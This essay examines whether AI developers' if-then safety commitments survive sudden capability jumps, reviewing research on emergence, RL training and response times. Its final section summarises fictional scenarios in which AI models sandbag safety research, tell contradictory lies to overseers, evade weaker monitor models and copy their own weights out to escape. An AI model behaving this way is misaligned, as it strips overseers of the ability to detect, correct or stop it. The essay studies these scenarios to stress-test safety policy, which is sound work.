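# Sudden capability jumps during AI training: testing whether developers' if-then safety commitments hold

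## What an if-then commitment is, and how a jump during training strains it

An if-then commitment is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's promise that if one of its models reaches a stated dangerous capability, the developer will take a stated measure, such as adding safeguards or stopping. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called the capability threshold. Developers publish these promises in documents known generically as frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

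METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea with a few advisers in 2023 and took it to AI companies. The aim, according to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), is to keep protective measures ahead of the models' dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these promises remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

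Safeguards need to be ready before a model crosses the capability threshold that requires them. This is hard when the model crosses it suddenly, in the middle of a training run or between two scheduled assessments, while the safeguards are still unfinished.

### One commitment in detail

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, worked through a single example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His example is the danger that a model could give expert advice on chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still both know how and want to. A model that could replace the expert would make that knowledge available to anyone with access to the model.

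His threshold, which he calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to interactively coach a malicious person until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He explains in the notes that the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. A substantial chance might mean anything above 10 percent.

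Once a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer may store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the tripwire.

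One reason to make these commitments in advance is that people who expect the capability next year and people who expect it never can sign the same text, since the sceptics commit themselves to little beyond running tests. A more practical reason is that strong security and reliable refusals take a long time to build, and a company that has written down what it will need can start hiring for it. Drawing on METR's work with companies, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) reports that managers stop treating security as a side activity once they see that missing safeguards could delay the next model. Anthropic (2026) likewise credits its own policy with pushing it to build the filters that now block weapons-related content. This is the company's account of itself, but it is specific about what the company built and why.

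A sudden jump also exposes a gap in the promise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a capability threshold as a condition for letting a risky activity go ahead, which is met if the model is below the threshold or if it is above and adequate safeguards are in place. After a sudden jump, the developer has a model above the threshold and safeguards that aren't ready, so it doesn't meet the condition. What it owes the public in that interval depends on its framework's halt clause, which sets out when training or development must stop. These clauses differ a good deal. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, though it did not lower its existing safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

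### How much happens before release

Developers build a frontier model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model gradually learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that they can test and resume training from.

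Post-training then refines the result. For current reasoning models, its most important part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developers usually alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied. Staff may begin using the model inside the company (internal deployment) after that, or even before post-training is complete. Public release comes last.

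It is hard to tell from outside how long the internal stage lasts. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that the best models are often in internal use months before release, but it is an advocacy newsletter and so a weak source for a figure. Outside testers have begun to treat this stage as worth testing. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin described a specialist who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious model and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment without anyone stopping it.

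Training can take a few months and internal use can add weeks or months more, so a dangerous model could exist for a good part of a year before any customer uses it. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, outsiders can steal the weights in that time, employees can misuse the model, and the model itself, acting as an agent, can pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly while training is still under way. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR also points out that withdrawing a model from public use ends misuse by customers, but stopping a training run leaves the weights on the company's disks, where a thief can still reach them. A developer that keeps a promise to halt training therefore stops the problem from growing but does not remove the risk that already exists.

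### The assumption under test

If-then commitments of this kind assume that capability grows slowly enough for scheduled assessments to give warning while the developer prepares safeguards.

The schedule exists because serious testing is slow. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which novices try to make an actual weapon with a model's help, but nobody can run it. Laboratory studies with harmless substitutes are possible but expensive and slow. So when he wrote, most developers relied on quick tests that were easier than the real task. A model that does badly on biology questions can hardly replace a biologist, but a developer learns much less when a model does well.

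Developers deal with this by setting an assessment interval, which is the most growth or time they allow between assessments. They also leave a safety margin, so that a test result somewhat below the capability they fear counts as a warning. Under its 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic planned a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold margin, because a training run might otherwise overshoot the threshold.

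Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method achieves with one unit of computation what used to take two, each unit spent with that method counts double. The measure is useful because it puts larger runs and better algorithms on one scale. But someone has to estimate the adjustment, and a good estimate requires trying the method first.

A margin on this scale gives warning only if dangerous capability rises more or less in step with effective compute. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly relies on evaluations to detect when a system is approaching a threshold, which assumes that capability rises gradually enough for the approach to be detected. For safeguards to be ready when the model crosses the threshold, the time it takes to move through the safety margin, minus the wait until the next assessment,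 must be at least as long as the developer needs to prepare them. A jump breaks this condition by cutting the time spent in the margin to days or to nothing.

### Where the crossing can fall

In a mid-run crossing, the model passes the threshold with weeks of training left. Each further day may make it more capable, and each checkpoint saved after the crossing is another dangerous model to secure. The developer does, however, have a training run it can stop.

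An existing model may instead cross the threshold because of a new method, without a large training run. If engineers find a better way to do RL training or to connect the model to tools, a model that was safe at its last assessment may no longer be. This is probably now the more pressing worry, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Such methods can also be cheap. They cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on the outputs of a stronger one, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a leading system from scratch. A testing schedule that waits for a big increase in raw computation would miss such a step, and one that uses effective compute would catch it only if someone redid the estimate immediately.

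In a late discovery, staff are already using the model when the developer learns what it can do. The tests may have come too late, or the elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test) may have been poor. METR asks developers, as a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. A developer that finds out afterwards has to put protections in place and also investigate who used the model, with what permissions, and what it did.

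### The four parts of response time

Response time is the time between a model crossing a threshold and adequate safeguards being in place. Splitting it into four parts, each with a different kind of evidence, helps show where the delay arose.

| Part | From | To | Evidence that would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The crossing | The first test result that raises an alarm | The assessment log, plus later tests on saved checkpoints to find the earliest one with the capability |
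| Determination | The alarm | The developer's finding that the model has crossed, or that it cannot rule this out | Dates of follow-up studies and of the written finding |
| Decision | The finding | An order to halt, restrict or carry on | Minutes, messages and the dated order |
| Safeguards in place | The order | Proof that the safeguards are adequate | Engineering records and reports from teams that tried to break the safeguards |

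Detecting that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends as much on how well testers elicit its abilities as on when they test it. Better prompting or fine-tuning of an old checkpoint can show that the model crossed the threshold weeks earlier than first measured, so any measured delay between crossing and detection is a minimum.

Determining whether a model has a dangerous capability has turned out harder than the designers of these policies expected. Painter warned in 2025 that it was becoming difficult to argue, for almost any of the threats, that a model lacked the capability. A year later Anthropic conceded that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, but that passing them does not make a strong case that the risk is high, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results remained ambiguous,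 partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

A developer can respond without waiting for long studies if it adds safeguards once it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, though some of those safeguards may prove unnecessary. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, as Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

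That burden was bearable because the safeguards themselves were bearable. When a finding would force a halt, people have a reason to prevent the finding. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, and the remark served his case for a change of policy. Still, insiders have little reason to volunteer something so unflattering. His account suggests that when a decision would be disruptive, people can take longer to determine whether it is required.

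The last part varies most. Filters against misuse need work from many departments. Engineers have to fit them into live products, someone has to decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and partners who sell the model elsewhere have to run the same filters. Painter mentions a developer with about thirty employees that feared strong security would take the entire team off research. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND's judgement that the highest level of protection, against the most capable states, is currently not possible. If a commitment requires that level, no date can be given for the end of this last part.

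### The example run, and what a stress test can show

The example run is an invented training run that lasts 100 days on 100,000 accelerators (the specialised chips used for training). Its size and length fall within the range that Bengio and colleagues give for pretraining. The run proceeds at constant speed, so each day adds the same amount of computation and a schedule written in terms of compute converts directly into dates. The model crosses a capability threshold on day 40, but the developer does not know this and has to find out through whatever tests its own rules require.

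The clean date in the example run is a simplification that favours the developer. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" for a model to cross. Real evidence tends to be a mix of results that point both ways, whereas the example run contains a definite fact that a good enough test could discover. A rule that fails even in the example is unlikely to work under real conditions.

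METR expected in 2023 that third parties would stress-test these policies. A stress test assumes the crossing happens and checks what the rule requires on each day. Does anything oblige the developer to test the model between day 40 and day 100? If a test indicates a crossing, does the duty to act cover the training run, or only the release? Who can order that action, and what happens to the checkpoints already saved? Any question the text leaves unanswered is a gap in the rule, however likely or unlikely the scenario is.

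This test can't show how likely a jump is, because day 40 is only an assumption. Estimating the likelihood requires evidence on how capabilities have grown during actual training. Finding a gap in a commitment also doesn't prove that the commitment should be stricter. Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments, made before anyone knows the circumstances, can force a company into costly measures that reduce risk very little, and can tempt its staff to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. Someone who accepts that argument may prefer to leave the gap to judgement. The test would still show who would make that judgement and how many days they would have.

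## How a capability can jump during training

In the example run, the crossing happens on day 40, but what caused it is unspecified. A tester has to specify a cause before the test can start. Scores can rise quickly because a larger model is better, a new mechanism forms inside the network, RL training works, or someone finds a better way to use an existing model. The evidence for these causes varies a lot in quality, and some of the cleanest comes from models far smaller than the ones the commitments cover.

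### Emergence with scale

The debate began with comparisons between small and large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of tasks that small models failed and large ones could do. Wei, Tay and colleagues called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums over several orders of magnitude of training computation. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, then did far better than chance.

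GPT-3 at every size also scored no better than chance on a test of word meanings. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with roughly eight times the computation and no major change of design. A developer who blames a model's design for a low score on a dangerous-capability test could make the same mistake.

The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A lot of tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If a task has L steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, it solves the whole task with probability p to the power of L. For a 10-step task this gives:

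| Success at each step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task solved | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, improving a model's success rate per step from 80 to 95 percent raises the share of tasks it solves from about 11 percent to about 60 percent. Small test sets make the change look sharper. At 50 percent per step, the model solves about one task in a thousand, so it would score zero on a 100-task test nine times out of ten.

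Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they added enough test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original scoring. They also found that two scoring rules that give no partial credit accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. They cautioned that language models may still have some abilities that really do appear abruptly.

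The reply is less reassuring if the danger is all-or-nothing. If a model coaches someone through nine steps of making a weapon and the person fails at the tenth, they have no weapon. For that threat, the relevant number is the 60 percent, however smooth the underlying curve is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes this point about general capabilities, and adds that researchers may find the right smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, too late for it to serve as a warning.

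That objection seems right about the danger but perhaps too pessimistic about forecasting. Where experts can list the steps of a dangerous task in advance, testers can measure each one. Suppose that in the example run, success per step rises by half a percentage point a day and reaches 79.5 percent on day 40. The model then solves 10 percent of 10-step tasks, the level Karnofsky suggested might count as a substantial chance. On day 20 it solved under 3 percent, which is hard to tell from zero on a small test, but its success per step was already 69.5 percent and rising steadily. By day 70 it solves 57 percent. A tester who tracked only completed tasks would see little sign of this rise until the model had passed the 10 percent level.

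In real tasks, steps depend on one another, which Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge their formula does not account for. A model that notices its mistakes can also go back and fix them.

### Abrupt changes inside one run

All of this evidence compares finished models. A crossing on day 40 would happen within a single training run, and the classic example of a jump within a run is the induction head. Language models contain attention heads, small components that determine which earlier words the model draws on when it predicts the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it, so a model that has read "Harry Potter" once predicts "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry".

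*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that induction heads form within a short window of training, and that the model's ability to learn from the text in front of it changes at the same time. The researchers looked for an outside cause and found none. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window, and some small models trained on different data went through the same transition. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) confirmed the connection in a model simple enough to describe with 19 numbers. Three of those numbers make up an induction head, and the model's errors fell as those three grew.

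Grokking is the more dramatic example. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small algorithmic puzzles. Some networks memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, and only much later rose to perfect scores. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it in the algorithmic puzzles. How suddenly a network learns therefore depends partly on the training setup.

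More recent work has answered the scoring objection for at least some skills. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked individual skills through the training of Pythia, a public family of small language models with saved checkpoints. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each from different random starting points. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability a model assigned to the correct next item stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise. Copying the later checkpoint's attention patterns into a few heads of the earlier one recovered most of the missing ability.

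Those checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps. In a 100-day run with the same proportions, the ability would have appeared within about 17 hours.

When a skill appeared in these experiments depended partly on chance. The same skill appeared at different points in different runs, some of the smallest models never learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split, again under a continuous measure, among models trained to add numbers, with some succeeding and others failing depending on their random start. A developer that tests a smaller model first may therefore learn that a skill is coming but not when.

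*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used tests closer to the broad ones that developers use. It scored intermediate checkpoints on two large collections of exam questions, using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three scores began to improve only after the pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of scoring explains some reported jumps but not others, and that researchers still can't tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

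None of this shows a dangerous capability appearing in 17 hours. The Pythia experiments tested how well models that are tiny by current standards predict a single next item. Coaching someone through a weapons project presumably takes many skills, which a model learns at different times, and many small jumps added together can look like smooth improvement. The worrying exception would be a task for which the model lacks only one essential skill, because learning it could make performance jump.

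### Reinforcement learning

The best-documented large rise within a single run comes from RL training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a large pretrained model with RL alone, rewarding correct final answers and the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. The run took about 198 hours, just over eight days, on 512 chips.

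*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the computation at 3.75 percent of what DeepSeek had used for pretraining. The example run's 100,000 accelerators supply that many chip-hours in about an hour. The training could not actually be completed in an hour, because each step must finish before the next can start, but the amount of computation clearly does not limit the speed of such a rise.

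Most of R1-Zero's gain came gradually over the run, but its scores and the length of its answers both jumped at step 8,200, when the engineers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The word "wait", which the model uses to interrupt itself and reconsider, was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and appeared often, but in bursts, after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned different kinds of reflection at different stages, but the answers became longer at nearly the same time, which may explain part of the increase.

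A familiar example of a step between two models is OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to o1 in 2024. OpenAI trained o1 with RL to reason at length before answering, and o1 did far better than GPT-4o on competition mathematics. Anyone following public releases saw a jump, but it is weaker evidence for the example run than R1-Zero is, because comparing two finished models can't show how the gain built up during training, and because o1 also uses much more computation on each answer.

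Testers may be able to see such a rise coming if RL mostly makes a model use abilities that it already has but rarely shows. They can look for these abilities beforehand by letting the earlier checkpoint try each problem many times. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's single-attempt success on a planning puzzle called BoxNet rose from 3.8 percent to 9.9 percent after RL on mathematics. Before RL, the model could already solve 34 percent of the problems when it had 1,024 attempts at each.

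Repeated sampling doesn't reveal every capability that later training can bring out, however. In the same experiment, RL also raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34 to 51 percent. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found something similar in small models trained to play chess. RL strengthened good moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it brought out correct moves the model had almost never played, along with some wrong ones. The hard cases matter most for a capability threshold, and they are also where sampling an earlier checkpoint is most likely to find no correct answer.

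### Improvements after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys five kinds of technique for improving a model that has already been trained: giving it tools, prompting it better, surrounding it with software that guides it through longer tasks, picking the best of several answers, and generating better data for fine-tuning. The paper compares them by estimating each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique.

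Most of the techniques produced a gain of more than fivefold, and some produced more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. A developer could therefore apply one good technique in an afternoon and improve a model more than would the fourfold growth in effective compute that Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed between tests.

These estimates come from published results rather than from experiments designed for the purpose, and they predate reasoning models. They also depend on the benchmark, since a technique that helps a lot with mathematics may not help with biology. Two techniques worth a factor of 5 each may overlap, so together they may be worth less than a factor of 25. But the central finding, that large gains can take little compute, has held up well. R1-Zero's RL training, for example, produced a large improvement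 with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

A technique's value can also change with the model. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step did not help until models reached about 10²³ training operations. Fine-tuning on written instructions harmed models at 7 × 10²¹ operations and helped them at 10²³. A team that tries a technique on an early checkpoint and drops it as useless may miss its effect on a checkpoint from thirty days later.

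### How much of this is predictable

Pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as computation grows, which is the first reason to expect capabilities to grow gradually. Wei and colleagues cite curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore forecast a large run's loss from smaller runs. But a safety team needs to know about particular abilities, which follow the loss less reliably.

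One way to predict when an ability will appear is to make it appear earlier, in smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on tasks where they had previously done no better than guessing. The ability then appeared at a smaller scale than it would have without fine-tuning. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they could estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without it. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times the computation would have the ability. They tested the method on four standard language benchmarks where that scale was already known, so it is not yet clear how well it works for an ability that no model has shown.

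RL training has been more regular than the sudden changes described above suggest. Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to their runs. After computation C, a run has reached 1 / (1 + (M/C)^B) of its eventual gain, where M is the computation needed to reach half the gain and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 2, the model has a fifth of the gain at half of M and four fifths at twice M, so three fifths of the gain comes within a fourfold increase in RL computation. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

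A predictable rise can still be fast. The prediction was for performance on test questions from the same collection as the training questions. The fit left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made it less stable, and some other training recipes broke down before they got far enough to predict.

Cheng and colleagues tried to predict abilities outside the training domain, which is harder. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of RL training, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The forecasts held for mathematics and average scores but were much less reliable for coding and planning. This is a problem for forecasting capability thresholds, because a threshold concerns one ability rather than an average, and developers rarely train for the dangerous ability directly.

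Other studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether progress during RL is predictable. Shen and colleagues varied the amounts of pretraining and RL, and found that a chess model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of RL. The pattern also held for a billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reports that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. However, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) made accurate predictions at 10 to 100 times the computation in Craftax, a game environment, but found that no single simple law described progress throughout training. It argues against expecting scaling laws for RL environments in general.

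Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has risen fairly steadily. This is good evidence that models in general don't leap ahead without warning, but it is poor evidence about any single dangerous capability, because an average over many tests can stay smooth even when scores on individual tests jump. The index also compares released models rather than checkpoints within a training run.

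### A jump in the model or in the measurement

A score can also jump because the testers changed their method. They may have improved their prompts, allowed longer answers or changed the scoring rule. To check whether the model itself changed, they can run the new method on an older checkpoint. If the older checkpoint also scores high, the model already had the ability and the earlier tests missed it, but if it still scores low, the model has changed.

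A longer limit on answer length may explain R1-Zero's jump at training step 8,200 in two ways. It may have let the existing model finish reasoning that it previously had to cut short, or it may have let training teach the model something new. Testing the checkpoint from step 8,000 with the longer limit would help distinguish these explanations.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes four checks for a claimed jump: whether it still appears with a different metric, when the questions are split into groups, and with different prompts, and whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it. On another mathematics test, splitting the problems by difficulty showed that R1-Zero reached 90 to 95 percent on the easier ones early and stayed there, while its score on the hardest rose from about 55 to 90 percent. The average over all the problems would have understated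 the change on the hardest ones, which a safety team would care about.

A measurement jump is no less serious for the people responding to it, since it may mean that the last clean assessment was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that using a new elicitation method within a laboratory is a deliberate choice. This gives a developer some control, because it can try the method on a secured checkpoint before other staff use it. But it can't control what outsiders discover about a model that is already public.

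### Which jumps to test

The table ranks the jumps by how strong the evidence is that each could happen in a current frontier model. A lower rank doesn't mean a jump would do less harm.

| Jump | Best evidence | Main weakness | Form in the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steep gain during RL training | DeepSeek's record of R1-Zero; the curves of Khatri and colleagues | Mostly mathematics, with automatic checking of answers | The model passes through the safety margin in about a week, from day 33 to day 40 |
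| 2. Step from a new technique or setting | The survey by Davidson and colleagues; R1-Zero's longer answers | Estimated sizes that vary with the task | Engineers change a setting on day 40 and the score jumps the same day |
| 3. Smooth progress on an all-or-nothing task | The arithmetic of repeated steps; GPT-3's scores under different metrics | Real steps depend on one another, and models can correct mistakes | Success per step rises steadily, and completed tasks pass 10 percent on day 40 |
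| 4. Sudden arrival of one narrow skill | Induction heads; the Pythia runs of Baherwani and colleagues | Small models and simple tasks | A missing skill arrives within a day and completes a capability that was otherwise ready |
| 5. Broad dangerous capability from nothing, with no change of method | No direct observation; extrapolation from the narrow skills | Everything above about averages and smooth loss counts against it | The model scores at chance on day 39 and above the threshold on day 40 |

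The top two could easily change places. R1-Zero is a direct observation at large scale, but it is only one run from one developer. The techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed are many and varied, but the sizes of their effects are less certain. The two can also occur together, as in R1-Zero's run. A tester with time for only one scenario should probably combine them in a week of rapid improvement under RL, with a change of settings near the end that takes the model over the threshold. A developer can't dismiss this scenario as science fiction, and it leaves a few days in which a good monitoring system could have raised the alarm.

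The last row is still useful as an extreme case. If a commitment holds even in that case, the developer doesn't need to settle the argument about emergence before relying on the commitment.

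## How published AI scenarios depict labs meeting unexpected capability

A stress test needs to describe the people involved as well as the capability jump. They might include the engineer on duty when the score changes, a colleague who doubts the result and an executive worried about a competitor. Technical papers leave these people out, but a tester can borrow them from fiction and narrative forecasts.

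The longest of these scenarios is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the writer Gwern, covers a single experiment almost hour by hour. *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (2026), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, is a fictional news report in which Anthropic stops training new models. It includes both real and invented statements by public figures.

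Between them, these texts contain five episodes in which a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer had prepared for.

### Three episodes at OpenBrain

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that in January 2027 is training a model called Agent-2 with almost continuous RL. OpenBrain replaces the weights with a newer version every day, so the model never really finishes training. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The company decides not to release the model but keeps training it and using it for research. It gives up little by doing this, because it wanted Agent-2 for research anyway. In February, Chinese spies steal the weights. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

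Under a framework that applied only to release, OpenBrain would be compliant here. Daily updates also make assessment harder than most frameworks account for, because by the time testers finish a report on one version, staff are using another.

Agent-3 arrives in March, partly because of a change that lets the model reason in streams of numbers instead of words. Another cause is a training loop in which the model uses a lot of computation to find good answers, then learns to produce them with less computation. The result is a superhuman programmer, which is what OpenBrain wanted, so nobody treats the jump as a warning. The company had agreed to share its models with AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, before deployment. But it had defined deployment as external deployment only, so it doesn't tell the institute about Agent-3.

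In July OpenBrain gives outside evaluators a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, a week before releasing it. One evaluator fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons, which OpenBrain had removed from Agent-3's training data, and finds that it can guide amateurs alarmingly well. OpenBrain releases the model anyway. Users can't easily trick it into helping with such weapons, but a thief with the weights could retrain it. The evaluator's result comes four months after Agent-3, and the story mentions no earlier test like it.

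In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September. It is better at AI research than any human and takes about three weeks to train, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes. Copies of it make algorithmic progress about fifty times faster. *AI 2027* illustrates such a multiplier with a training cost that halves every year. At fifty times the speed, it would halve about every seven days, and effective compute would grow fourfold in about two weeks without any new chips. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which called for a test at every fourfold increase, would then have required one about every two weeks, at least until the improvements began to run out.

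The evidence against Agent-4 consists of several odd results. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing it badly. Probes that read the model's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Each result could have an innocent explanation, but together they worry the safety researchers enough that they write a memo asking the company to shelve the model. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

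In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The company and the government set up a joint Oversight Committee only after the leak. It votes 6–4 to carry on in the ending where humans go extinct, and 6–4 to slow down in the ending where they survive.

Even after the vote to slow down, the company doesn't shut Agent-4 off at once. It first cuts the link through which the model's copies share memories. Then it brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question frozen versions of the model from one and two weeks earlier. The versions are kept apart and tell contradictory lies, which finally persuades the leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The saved checkpoints are useful to testers here, though discussions of security tend to treat them only as something to protect.

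### A routine experiment, and an announced pause

In Gwern's story, a researcher at an invented company called MoogleBook starts a training run because a reviewer wants more data for his paper, then goes out to the bars. At three in the morning the model, HQU, suddenly learns to solve a whole class of problems in a new way. Nobody is watching, and the change is only a small bump within the usual noise on a graph that averages over all its tasks. HQU has live internet access for its training tasks, which it uses to break into a badly written website and copy its weights out. The alarms for outgoing data don't go off, and the researcher is still asleep.

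In this story, an international agreement requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for any run above 50,000 petaflop-days. That is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly a fifth of what *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4. The drafters set the limit below the more than 75,000 petaflop-days used in an earlier accident. HQU's run is under the limit, so nobody has to report it. The limit counts raw computation instead of effective compute, and it leaves out the computation used to produce the datasets and older models that the new run draws on.

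*Anthropic's Pause* starts after the decision, when Anthropic announces that it is pausing the training of new models indefinitely but will keep selling its existing products. The company says internal evaluations found its safety techniques inadequate for models this capable. Anonymous sources disagree about the details. One says the new model followed its written principles only on the surface, and another says it could talk its way past the weaker models meant to monitor it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members own no shares in the company, have approved the pause, but nobody cites a clause of the company's own framework.

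| Episode | Cause of the jump | Who notices | Who decides, and how soon | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | Continuous RL with daily updates | The safety team | The company; delay not given | None cited |
| Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini | Reasoning without words, and a self-improvement loop | An outside evaluator, four months after Agent-3 | The company, within a week of the test | A promise to share models, avoided by defining "deployment" narrowly |
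| Agent-4 | A more efficient design found by Agent-3 | Agent-3, then safety researchers | A new joint committee, the month after the memo | None cited in the debate |
| HQU | Left open; several possible causes | Nobody | Nobody | A compute limit that the run stays below |
| Anthropic's pause | Not given | The company's evaluators | The company, with its board and trust; delay not given | None cited |

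### What the episodes have in common

Evaluators raise the alarm in the Agent-2, Agent-3-mini and Anthropic episodes, so these stories don't quite support the conclusion that tests fail and dangerous capability is discovered by accident. However, only the Agent-3-mini test has a clear place in a schedule, the week before release. The stories don't explain why anyone tested Agent-2 or the fictional Anthropic model when they did. A developer can't copy those two examples and needs a rule that would trigger a test.

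The best-supported pattern is that OpenBrain keeps using a model while people argue about a danger that someone at the company has already recognized. Detection takes up less of the response time in the plot than determination and decision. The Agent-4 story also shows what happens when nobody has settled in advance who decides, since the committee that votes did not exist when the safety researchers wrote their memo.

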